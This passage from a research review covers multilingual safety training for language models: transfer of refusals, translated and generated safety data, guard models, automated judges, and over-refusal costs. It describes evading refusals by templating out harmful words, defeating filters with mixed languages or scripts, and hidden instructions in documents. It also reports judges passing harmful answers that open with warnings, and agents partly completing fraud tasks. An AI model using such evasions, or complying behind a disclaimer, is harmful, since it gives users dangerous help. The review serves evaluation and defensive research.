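| An equal number chosen at random | 13.06% | 8.96% |
| All parameters | 3.76% | 8.89% |

Training randomly chosen parameters produced 63% of the improvement in the neuron study and 85% in the pathway study, so most of the benefit for this model came from the translated safety data. Selecting the parameters carefully added the rest. These methods change far fewer parameters but don't save any data, because each language still gets a full set of translated prompts and refusals.

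The results for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, support the same conclusion. In the pathway study, LoRA tied with the selected pathways on Gemma (2.54% each) and came close on Llama (5.94%). The neuron study reports that LoRA made Llama slightly less safe, but it lists identical LoRA results for Gemma and Llama on both test sets, so at least one model's results are probably a mistake.

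For Qwen 3 8B, the pathway study found a large advantage for training only the selected parameters, with a rate of 8.29% compared with 24.48% after training all parameters. But Zhang and colleagues got 9.25% when they trained all parameters of the same model. Miao and colleagues also give two different starting rates for Qwen on MultiJail, 15.17% and 28.11%, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage is.

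### How much data transfer can save

In the neuron study, Zhang and colleagues compared training the same neurons on only the English prompts and refusals with training them on the English data plus translations. The table shows MultiJail attack success rates.

| Model | Original | English data only | English and translated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.93% | 23.49% | 1.59% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.86% | 21.72% | 8.75% |
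| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.47% | 10.98% | 2.22% |

Training on English data alone helped Llama greatly but made Gemma less than half as safe as before. On a second test set, Gemma's rate rose from 7.77% to 42.88%. English-only training never reduced safety like this in RefusEU, but the models there started without refusals and had much more to gain. Training on the translated data also used several times as many examples, so some of its advantage could come from quantity.

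A developer may still be able to leave out some languages. Both teams removed one language at a time from the training data and tested the model in that language. Without any Bengali examples, Llama's rates of unsafe answers in Bengali fell from 66% and 73% on two test sets to 13% and 15%. With Bengali included, they were 0.6% and 6%. In the pathway study, the average rate for five left-out languages fell from 10.10% to 3.87% on Gemma. Data in other languages can thus prevent most unsafe answers in a language with no training data, but adding data in that language reduces the rate further.

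The table sums up what each method needs beyond a model with good English refusals.

| Method | Non-English data | Languages with results but no data |
|---|---|---|
| English DPO against toxic text | None | At least 16 |
| MPO | 100 translated prompts per language, each with a safe and an unsafe answer | None |
| Self-distillation | Translated prompts in three languages, without answers | Six |
| Shared neurons | Translated prompts and refusals | Five, left out one at a time |
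| Shared pathways | Translated prompts and refusals | Five, left out one at a time |

Self-distillation reduces the data needed the most, since it requires no written answers and improved safety in several languages without any training data in those languages. MPO shows that a small number of pairs can be enough. Nobody has yet tested how few prompts self-distillation needs.

### Small models and translated tests

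None of the models in these training experiments has more than 9 billion parameters. Results for small models may not hold for large ones. In RefusEU, safety data in low-resource languages clearly helped only the 70-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to try MPO on larger models.

The two main test sets for refusals, MultiJail and AdvBench-X, are also translated from English, and so is the non-English training data. The results therefore don't show whether refusals carry over to local harms. Oppong and colleagues wrote localized prompts that could test this, but no one has used them to evaluate any of the training methods.

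The experiments use Swahili, Bengali and a few other languages to represent low-resource languages. None of the training experiments includes Hausa, Twi or Amharic, where the link to English refusals looks weakest. The method would be most valuable in such languages because they have little safety data, but it may also work worst there.

The rankings of the methods are less reliable than the improvements over the original models. On MultiJail in Bengali, Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 65.71% for the original Llama 3.1 8B, while Zhao and colleagues had earlier measured 49.52%. Yet both papers report the same figures for DPO and MPO, to the second decimal. The later paper probably took these figures from the earlier one, which would mean that it compares methods tested under different procedures. A difference of two or three points between MPO and a newer method could come from the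 judge or the test settings. A developer choosing between them would need to test both on the same model, with the same judge and in the languages that matter to its users.

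## How is non-English safety data made, and is translation good enough?

Translating English prompts is good enough for much of the safety data a developer needs if the translation program handles the language well and speakers check the output. In some languages, much of the output can be unusable, and translation can't add local harms missing from the English prompts. Developers can also generate prompts with a language model or ask native speakers to write them, and some recent datasets combine these methods.

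| Route | Steps | Example and scale | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate English prompts, then ideally have speakers check them | XSafety: 28,000 items in 10 languages | Lost or changed meaning, foreign names and settings |
| Generation | One language model writes prompts and another judges them | MSafeTemp: about 2 million prompts in up to 60 languages | Repetition, refusals by the generating model, errors that no person sees |
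| Native authorship | Recruit speakers, train them, and have them write and label prompts | Aya red-teaming: 7,419 prompts in 8 languages | Slow work, few languages |

In their review of 43 multilingual studies, Krasnodębska and colleagues name eight that relied entirely on machine translation and ten that built their data by hand. Other teams translated by hand, collected text from social media, or had a model generate prompts that people then proofread. Data from different projects is hard to merge because researchers name and define the categories of harm differently. The number of categories ranges from one to 44.

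A large dataset can also contain little data on any one problem. If XSafety's items are spread evenly over its ten languages and 14 safety issues, each language has 200 prompts per issue.

### What goes wrong in translation

Translation errors cause different problems in training data than in tests. The Bengali version of MultiJail turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, which distorted a test result. In a training set, the same error would pair a harmless question with a refusal and teach the model to over-refuse.

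Some requests are hard to translate because the harm depends on how several details combine. Shukla and colleagues (2026), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that such harms often change meaning in translation. Ge and colleagues (2025) developed a translation method meant to keep the toxicity of the original text. Ordinary translation programs also corrupt code, formulas and web links, so the team that filtered Hindi preference data used a large language model to translate.

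Two guard models give some evidence that localized training data works better than translated data. LionGuard 2, a moderation model for Singapore, became less accurate when naively translated data was added to its training set. CultureGuard was trained on data that a language model adapted to each culture and native speakers checked. It did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. These results may not hold for assistants, which have to write refusals as well as detect harmful content.

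### African experts and machine translation

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, give figures on how much translation quality varies between languages. Olofsson presents their benchmark as an alternative to Western safety categories, because it starts from questions by African doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts. But software did most of the rest:

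1. The experts wrote 8,091 questions in seven languages for a Google project called the Amplify Initiative. Abdullahi and colleagues used some of the English ones.
2. GPT-5 read each question, together with its topic and country, and wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond.
3. Two other language models wrote conversations for each question, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks them.
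4. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into 11 African languages.
5. A GPT-based program scored the translated test items, and the team kept an item only if its rules and its conversation both scored above 70%.

To choose the 70% cutoff, the team had four volunteers read 20 items each in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. The table shows the results for eight of the 11 languages.

| Language | Average score, rules | Average score, conversations | Test items translated | Test items kept |
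|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 345 | 345 |
| Swahili | 93.3% | 97.0% | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | 82.9% | 96.4% | 344 | 318 |
| Hausa | 66.4% | 93.3% | 468 | 278 |
| Yoruba | 54.3% | 92.4% | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | 48.6% | 93.0% | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | 42.6% | 92.4% | 388 | 98 |
| Tumbuka | 0.0% | 0.4% | 261 | 0 |

The same program, given the same kind of English text, translated every Swahili item acceptably but only a quarter of the Igbo ones. The conversations scored well in every language except Tumbuka, while the rules often scored poorly, perhaps because they are dense conditional sentences. Short, plain requests might therefore translate better than the items in the table did.

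Because the scoring required a lot of computation, Abdullahi and colleagues applied it only to the test items. The dataset's training portion has 1,854 Igbo items. If these resemble the Igbo test items, about three quarters would fail the same check, and a developer who used them unfiltered would train on a lot of faulty text.

The translation scores may be wrong in some languages. The translated rules scored higher in Ewe than in Zulu or Swahili, yet when the team combined English rules with translated conversations, models misjudged 41% of the Ewe items and only 19% of the Swahili ones. The team attributes this to the models knowing little Ewe. But the gap could also come from poor Ewe translations that were scored too high, because the scoring program is based on a language model and the volunteers who helped set the cutoff didn't include an Ewe speaker.

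The benchmark tests how well models recognise a broken rule. DeepSeek-3.1, the best model on the fully translated items, had an F1 score of 98.4 in English and 80.6 when both the rules and the conversation were translated. F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that English-centred benchmarks overestimate safety in other languages. Their data supports this in that models did worse on the same items after translation. It doesn't show which harms a translated American test would have missed, because they compared English and African-language versions of their own items, not two different tests.

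There is weak evidence that local knowledge matters. Even in English, models made errors on 6.5% of items about politics and 6.3% of those about culture and religion, compared with 5.7% for health and 5.3% for education. The team attributes the difference to local norms, but it is only about one percentage point.

Other groups have built local benchmarks, such as IndoSafety (2025) for Indonesian languages. Neuwinger and colleagues say this kind of work makes tests more valid locally, but note that it concentrates on selected regions or on guard models. They tried to create local content in dozens of languages without native authors.

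### How MSafeTemp works

Generating harmful prompts in many languages runs into an unexpected obstacle. If a developer asks a well-aligned model to translate a harmful request, the model may refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues get around this by first removing the words that make the request harmful, so that the model translates only a template. One of their English starting prompts, or seeds, asks for a message that urges students to join in bullying a classmate. It goes through these steps:

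1. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, replaces the harmful words with labelled gaps. The seed becomes a request for a message urging a "target group" to join in a "harmful activity" against a "victim". A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the template still makes sense.
2. Gemma translates the text around the gaps and writes two paraphrases. The second model checks the translation, and Gemma repairs only the parts with faults.
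3. Gemma fills the gaps with generic harmful terms in the new language. In one German version, football fans harass a referee. Each template gets up to five sets of terms, so a seed can produce 15 harmful prompts per language.
4. Gemma also fills the gaps with harmless terms, which gives a harmless request with nearly the same wording.
5. Where local terms fit, Gemma takes them from the cultural card for that language and rewrites the sentence around them. The localized German version names a real far-right movement and uses an insult for naturalised citizens.

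The training collection starts from 2,500 English seed prompts in the WildGuard data and covers 44 languages. The team used 2,000 of the seeds for training and kept the other 500, and everything derived from them, for testing. A separate test collection expands 200 seeds from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, into 60 languages.

Nearly all the templates (99.5% in the WildGuard collection) passed the checks, but the judging model accepted only 52% of the harmless versions and found a suitable use for local terms in 28% of the templates. As a result, about 5% of the 1.84 million WildGuard-based prompts are localized, and another 11% are harmless.

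The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests. Each WildGuard seed produced over 700 prompts on average, which differ in language, wording and the terms used to fill the gaps but share a basic scenario. The terms are varied, with no single harmful term making up more than 1% of those in any language, although the model often reuses character names such as Elena and Sofia. But the scenarios come from 2,500 prompts chosen from an English dataset, of which 2,490 are jailbreak attempts and the largest category is erotic content. A local harm without a counterpart among these seeds is unlikely to appear in any of the 44 languages.

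The cultural cards limit how much local content the method can add. In the WildGuard collection, they list between 19 and 68 terms per language. Swahili has the shortest list, and five of its 19 terms account for 77% of the local terms in its prompts. French has 65 terms, and the top five account for 31%. The researchers reviewed the cards by hand only for a few languages they know and used another language model to check the rest.

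### Do localized prompts find more failures?

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on HarmBench, and the table shows the attack success rates. The English versions use the same templates and generic terms as the translated ones, so comparing these two columns isolates the effect of language better than comparing the translations with the original prompts. The three researchers helped build the newest version of Apertus, a family of fully open models.

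| Model | Original English prompts | English versions | Translated versions | Localized versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
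| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Olmo is the clearest example of why testing only in English isn't enough. It refused all 200 original English prompts but gave unsafe answers to nearly one in seven translations.

Llama had the opposite problem, but most of the 7.7-point gap between the original and translated prompts comes from rewriting the requests, not from changing the language. Its rate drops from 13.0% on the original prompts to 8.0% on the rewritten English versions. Neuwinger and colleagues describe Llama as most vulnerable in English, but that is true only in comparison with the average. Their figures for four individual languages are higher than the English one: Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%), Japanese (14.5%) and Bengali (14.0%).

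The effect of translation also depends on the seed prompts. Gemma responded more safely to the HarmBench prompts after they were translated, but on the WildGuard test prompts its rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.8% for the English originals to 3.2% for the translations.

In language-by-language comparisons, localized prompts had a lower attack success rate than generic ones for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuard, perhaps because naming an extremist group makes the harm more obvious. But in the German bullying example, a smaller Olmo model refused all five generic versions and complied with the localized one. That version was also more serious than the original, because it called on an extremist movement to harass people. The researchers acknowledge that a local term can make a request more severe, so a difference between the two kinds of prompt doesn't necessarily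 come from local knowledge.

To separate the effect of the terms from that of the wording, they also ran a test that changed only the terms. Local and generic terms produced unsafe answers about equally often, but often for different requests. Of the requests that got an unsafe answer with at least one kind of term, only 40–45% got one with both. Of the rest, about 45% got one only with local terms.

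Neuwinger and colleagues take this as evidence that localized data finds failures that translation misses. It does, but a second set of generic terms might also find new failures. On HarmBench, at least 83% of each model's unsafe answers came from templates that led to unsafe answers with some generic terms but not others. Apertus-70B gave unsafe answers to 12.3% of the templates when each was tried with one set of terms, and to 29.9% when each was tried with all sets. Measuring how much culture adds would require comparing the overlap in failures between local and generic terms with the overlap between two sets of generic terms.

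Developers have good reason to test several versions of each request. Each HarmBench seed has about 870 translated versions, and for every request that Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B had refused in its original form, at least one version got an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing also made the WildGuard prompts more effective against all seven models in that comparison, by up to 3.7 points, but not the HarmBench prompts. The team's explanation is that a HarmBench prompt is a single direct sentence, while a WildGuard prompt is a long story or role-play, and paraphrasing changes its framing.

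### What native speakers thought of the prompts

The safety experts who checked the dataset's labels also rated its prompts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the prompts averaged 4.43 for natural wording and 4.46 for cultural fit. These are good scores for machine-generated text, but they are based on 15 completed forms in 11 languages. Two were in English, where the average for wording was 4.99. Without those two, the overall wording average would be about 4.34.

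Greek and French prompts scored lowest. Greek prompts averaged 3.38 for wording and 3.23 for cultural fit, and French prompts averaged 3.64 and 3.90, with only one rater for each language. Raters mentioned awkward word choice, literal translations, unfamiliar institutions and scenarios that made little sense. If a model has trouble with French, a high average score across languages isn't enough for a developer to assume that its Amharic is fine.

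Apart from Chinese, all the rated languages are European. Nobody rated prompts in Amharic, Yoruba, Swahili or Bengali, although all four are in the training collection. The study therefore provides little evidence about the languages with the least human-written data, where machine-made data would be most useful.

### Training on the generated data

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained models on the WildGuard collection. They began with one pass of SFT on a mix of refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instruction data. Gemma generated the safety answers and GPT-OSS-120B checked them. For DPO, they built preference pairs from the SFT model's own answers.

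The table shows results for four models that their developers had already post-trained. The attack success rates come from the multilingual HarmBench collection. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model | Attack success before | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | GSM8K before | GSM8K after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 80.2 | 72.4 |
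| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 84.0 | 68.5 |

All four models became safer, and the three that started above 10% improved greatly. They also lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics, nearly all of it during SFT. The researchers suspect the quality of the general instruction data in their mix. It fits this explanation that the maths score fell by only three points when they started from the Apertus-8B base model, which had no earlier post-training to lose. A developer who adds the same safety data to a better general mix might therefore lose much less maths performance, but an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

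The attack success rates may overstate the benefit for real users, because the test prompts were made with the same template method as the training data. The seeds are different, but the same model filled the gaps in both. The four models had far less room to improve on the Aya red-teaming prompts, which native speakers wrote. Their rates of harmful answers were 0.5% to 2.1% before the training and 0.1% to 0.5% after both stages. On a multilingual toxicity test, Olmo and the newer Apertus model improved, but Llama and Apertus-8B became slightly worse.

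Safety also improved by a similar amount in the 16 HarmBench languages that the training collection leaves out. Some of these are closely related to a training language, such as Bosnian, which is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. Others, such as Basque and Georgian, have no close relatives in the training data, so their results are a stronger test of whether safety carries over.

This supports using generated data for general harms, since a developer can get some benefit without producing it in every language. It is weaker support for the localized part of the method, because the training mix combines generic, harmless and local prompts, and the table doesn't separate out how much the small localized share contributed to the improvement.

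### The work of writing and checking

Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for this work as costly and slow. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* calls good answers expensive and difficult to produce, particularly in low-resource languages. A developer who uses native authors also has to find people who know both the language and the subject, and teach them what to write.

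*Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes how the African questions were made. Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda worked with local researchers, who trained experts through workshops and an app. The training covered generative AI, the harm it could do in Africa, and how to write questions that might provoke a bad answer. The experts then wrote questions and labelled them by topic. The pilot trained 259 people in five countries, but Abdullahi and colleagues count 155 experts in six, the sixth being South Africa. Some people may have taken the training without contributing, which could explain the lower number of experts but not the extra country.

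Machine-made data needs much less human labour, but someone still has to read harmful text to check it. MSafeTemp's raters needed professional experience in AI safety, content moderation or similar work. They were unpaid, unlike the native speakers whom Aakanksha and colleagues paid to write prompts. The forms opened with a warning that listed topics such as self-harm, sexual content and violent crime. The team limited each session to 40 prompts and about half an hour, and told participants where to find counselling. Raters saw only prompts, not model answers, and could skip any item or stop at any time. The French rater left the safety question blank for 17 of the 40 prompts.

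These precautions protect the raters but also limit how much they can check. The raters scored 440 different prompts, about 0.02% of the dataset. At 40 prompts per half hour, one person would need about 18,400 hours to read the training portion, or roughly ten years of full-time work. No developer is likely to pay for that, so people will only see a sample. It would make sense to draw that sample mainly from the languages that translation programs and language models handle worst, such as Igbo, and to have at least two speakers read each prompt.

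## Can reward models, guard models and automated judges score other languages?

Reward models, guard models and automated judges can give a useful first score in many languages, but they miss too many harmful answers for a developer to rely on them without human checks in each language. In the Japanese part of an international test, an automated judge passed more than half of the answers that people had found unacceptable.

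Besides reward models and guard models, developers use automated judges, which are general-purpose language models with written instructions for evaluating answers.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose someone asks in Telugu how to read a flatmate's messages. A model writes a plain refusal and also a longer answer, which warns that this is illegal and then explains how to do it. The judge notices the warning and marks the longer answer as safe and more helpful. The error can then spread:

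1. The developer makes a preference pair with the longer answer as the chosen one, and DPO makes such answers more probable.
2. A reward model trained on the pair learns to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning then favours them on other prompts.
3. A guard model trained on the same labels lets the answer through to the user.
4. The judge scores the finished model and counts these answers as safe, so the attack success rate doesn't reveal the problem.

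Developers are most exposed to scoring errors when they use the same model to select training data and to test the result. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same two guard models for both, but people also audited 1,200 of the chosen answers and found that all were valid refusals.

Random errors do less damage than consistent ones. If a judge picks the worse of two answers with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers contain, the reward model that best fits its labels will score the better answer $y_w$ above the worse answer $y_l$ by

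$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This gap is 2.2 when the judge is wrong 10% of the time, 0.85 at 30% and zero at 50%. The reward model that Shen and colleagues trained did no better than guessing in low-resource languages, so its scores carried almost no information. But a judge that consistently favors a warning followed by instructions trains the model to write that way, and more labels from the same judge strengthen this effect.

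### Reward models

The best-known test of reward models outside English is M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues released in 2024. It extends RewardBench, a set of English prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, to 22 other languages. The prompts cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

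*mR3* (2025) introduces a family of multilingual reward models. It cites M-RewardBench as evidence that existing reward models perform worse in other languages than in English. It describes research on multilingual reward models as very limited and names M-Prometheus (2025) as one of the few notable efforts. Many earlier multilingual models could only compare two answers, while mR3 models can also score answers in other ways and follow different scoring guidelines.

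Newer models do better on this test. Zhang and colleagues report that the reward model used for *CroCo* beat the original M-RewardBench baselines, although its preference data was entirely in English. This suggests that a strong multilingual base model can partly make up for a lack of preference data in other languages. However, the baselines date from 2024, and an overall score may hide weak results on safety. A reward model could recognise wrong answers to maths problems in Hindi and still score a harmful answer above a refusal.

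M-RewardBench also consists of translated items, so it barely covers local harms. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests cultural knowledge and finds that reward models do better in English and Chinese than in Thai and Vietnamese. Seven of the ten best models were generative reward models, which write a judgement instead of only producing a number. These work much like automated judges, so they may share the judges' tendency to favour responses with warnings.

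A reward model can also rank answers correctly within each language and still favour one language over another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares the scores that four reward models and several automated judges give to matching content in 23 languages. It finds a bias towards higher scores in lower-resource languages.

Suppose a reward model adds one point to every Swahili answer. M-RewardBench would not detect this, because the better Swahili answer would still get the higher score. The ranking in preference pairs with two Swahili answers would not change either. But a developer who keeps every training answer with a score above 3 would accept a Swahili answer that deserves 2.5 and reject an equally poor English one. Average scores would make the model being evaluated look better in Swahili than it is. In reinforcement learning, the extra point could reward a model for switching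 to Swahili when the user wrote in English.

### Guard models

Lemofouet and colleagues describe several guard models that researchers trained for languages other than English.

| Guard model | Training data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | 386,000 samples in nine languages, adapted to each culture | Also worked in languages without training data |
| SEALGuard | 266,000 local and translated prompts in nine languages | Stopped attacks 48% more successfully than Llama Guard |
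| LionGuard 2 | Data on harms in Singapore, including text that mixes languages | Beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks |
| MrGuard | Machine-made data in several languages | Average F1 over 15% higher across eight languages |

CultureGuard's result suggests that a guard model doesn't need training data in every language it covers. How much training in one language helps with another depends on the languages. Training on Hindi may help with Marathi, a closely related language, but do nothing for Hausa.

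SEALGuard's large advantage over Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, is harder to interpret because SEALGuard's training data and benchmark come from the same collection. Its training prompts may therefore have been closer in style to the test prompts than Llama Guard's were.

Developers can also translate a text into English and then classify it. In a 2025 study of toxic text that Lemofouet and colleagues cite, this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Developers can then reuse an English guard model, but translation errors can affect the label. In a language such as Igbo, where machine translation made many rules unusable for UbuntuGuard, a developer would need to test this approach before relying on it.

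Guard models can agree often by chance when they label most prompts unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues compared PolyGuard, Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini on prompts designed to be harmful, and the labels matched in more than 90% of cases. But two guard models that each labelled 95% of the prompts unsafe at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The team also found noticeable differences between PolyGuard and Llama Guard, and included in its dataset only prompts that both had labelled unsafe.

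### Can a guard model replace safety data?

A guard model is a reasonable substitute for some safety data when a company runs the assistant on its own servers. The company can add a language to the guard model without retraining the assistant, and it can use one guard model for several assistants. This may be the cheaper choice for a language with few users.

A guard model gives no protection when people download an open model and run it without the guard. It also doesn't provide a replacement for an answer it blocks. Someone who asks about self-harm in Tamil needs a considered reply in Tamil, but would get only an error message if the guard blocked the answer.

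Some attacks target the guard model directly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can mix several languages in one prompt to defeat filters trained mostly on single-language text, or write a request in a different script. Assistants that read documents and web pages may also encounter hidden instructions in a language that English-centred screening overlooks.

For most assistants, a guard model is therefore more useful as a second layer. If an assistant answers 10% of harmful prompts unsafely and the guard model misses half of those answers, 5% of the prompts still get an unsafe answer. If safety data first reduces the assistant's rate of unsafe answers to 2%, the same guard model leaves 1%.

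### The joint test in ten languages

The most detailed comparison of an automated judge with people comes from a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The institute first released the report in June 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test.

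The teams tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open models, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The report's total of over 6,000 new prompts includes the translations into all the languages. Some languages had only part of the set.

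A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Speakers of each language then judged the answers on the same two points, and the report treats their labels as correct. The table shows how often the model and the speakers disagreed.

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Swahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
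| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of digital text in a language doesn't explain this order, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. The mix of prompts may explain part of it. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English set that included them, and the Cantonese set had none. The judge often failed to recognise malicious intent in these prompts or to identify which of two conflicting instructions was safer to follow.

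### Half of the harmful answers passed

The Japanese team published more detailed counts for 400 prompts on privacy, intellectual property and crime.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge passed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

The judge disagreed with people about whether an answer was acceptable in only 10% of cases for Model 1 and about 5% for the other model, but it missed 49% and 63% of their unacceptable answers, respectively. Overall disagreement was low because most answers were acceptable. The judge ranked the two models in the right order, but a developer who relied on it would have estimated Model 1's rate of unacceptable answers at 10% instead of 20%.

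The judge also undercounted refusals in Japanese. It found 67 for Model 1 and 150 for Model 2, while people counted 152 and 224. In Swahili, the Kenyan team found that the judge labelled more answers as refusals than people did. Comparing Japanese and Swahili refusal rates from this judge would therefore be misleading.

The true disagreement in Japanese may be higher than these counts suggest. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts and which model had written each answer. This might have influenced their decisions, so the Japanese team recommends hiding this information in future tests.

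### Why people and the judge disagreed

Most often, the judge accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a legal professional. The judge considered this acceptable, but the human annotator thought the answer helped the user run the test.

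A better understanding of the language would not have prevented all of the judge's mistakes. Given a Telugu prompt about a fake advertising campaign that uses someone's likeness without permission, one model wrote step-by-step instructions in English and added a short section on ethics. The judge passed the answer because of that section. The answer was in English, so a judge with better Telugu could have made the same mistake.

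Recognizing other errors required local knowledge. The team that checked the Cantonese answers found that the judge ignored regional context and was too confident about what was fictional. It also accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas if they contained no detailed steps. Disagreement in Cantonese was low overall, but the remaining errors can still be important.

Whether a prompt describes a violation can depend on which country's law applies. The Cantonese team worked in Canada and applied Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe that copyright therefore no longer described a violation.

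People also disagreed with one another. Korean reviewers often differed on borderline answers, and one changed their mind on seeing the same answer again. A French annotator found an answer detailed enough to be harmful, while the English annotator accepted a similar one. Only one person annotated the Telugu answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 15.0% comes from the judge and how much from that person's standards.

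Telugu answers were also hard to score because many made little sense. One model replied in English to over 75% of the Telugu prompts, and many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant. Training on these labels might teach a model that nonsense is a safe answer. Vij and colleagues added a "not applicable" label during the test and recommend further labels for nonsense and mixed-language answers.

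### The next round, with agents

The same group of governments then tested agents, models that can use tools and carry out tasks, in July 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

This round used 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. Two automated judges scored everything the agent did, including its reasoning and its use of tools. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of the tasks, and the smaller one, which officially supports only English, on 23–41%.

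Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Swahili had been among the languages with the least disagreement in the earlier test, so a judge that scores chat well in a language may not score agents well in it.

Some of the judges' errors were basic. They treated one task as harmless even though it told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. In other cases, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

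Agents are probably harder to judge than chat answers, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because the models, tasks and judges were all different. The organisers also kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet this time, which alone could have raised the measured disagreement. With 156 tasks per language, a difference of a few points between languages means little.

The two judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so a developer can't correct their unsafe rates by adding the same amount in every language.

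Later work has moved towards other questions. The Singaporean regulator IMDA (2026) had over 80 people from 14 Asian countries test applications for data leaks, and its early findings were that applications may behave inconsistently across languages. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute summarises the network's first best-practice guide, including its advice on choosing benchmarks, making tests comparable and keeping records. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next.

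### How much human checking is needed

The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating automated judges separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them. It also recommends that developers report results by language and type of harm, along with how often human raters disagree.

The Japanese results show why developers need to have people check a random sample of the answers a judge passes, even though most of them will be fine. Every answer that the judge rejected was also unacceptable to people, so checking only the rejected answers would have found no errors. The judge passed 59 answers that people found unacceptable, which made up 11% of the passed answers for Model 1 and 5% for Model 2. Developers should also check some rejected answers, because the Mandarin and Swahili results show that judges can be too strict.

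If 11% of the passed answers in a large test were passed wrongly, a reader could estimate that rate to within about four percentage points by checking 200 of them. At the pace planned for MSafeTemp's raters, 40 prompts in half an hour, this would take the reader two and a half hours. Two readers in each of 30 languages would need 150 hours in total, or somewhat more because answers are longer than prompts. Most large developers could afford this, although qualified readers would be hard to find in some languages.

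If the judge's scores also guide training, developers should repeat the check after training. The model may learn to write the kinds of answers that the judge wrongly accepts, which would make the judge less accurate on the new model than on the old one. The repeat check should use at least two readers per language who can't see the judge's verdicts. If those readers often disagree, the developer needs a clearer definition of an acceptable answer before paying for more labels.

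## What does non-English safety training cost in refusals and ability?

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, give less useful answers or reply in the wrong language. These side effects vary widely between models, and in some they are much larger outside English. The attack success rate doesn't measure any of them, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of 0%. According to *PowerBench* (2026), models that refused more harmful requests in earlier tests also tended to refuse more safe ones.

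An invented example with two languages shows what a developer could miss.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts | 300 before, 50 after | 300 before, 50 after |
| Refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts | 30 before, 50 after | 30 before, 300 after |

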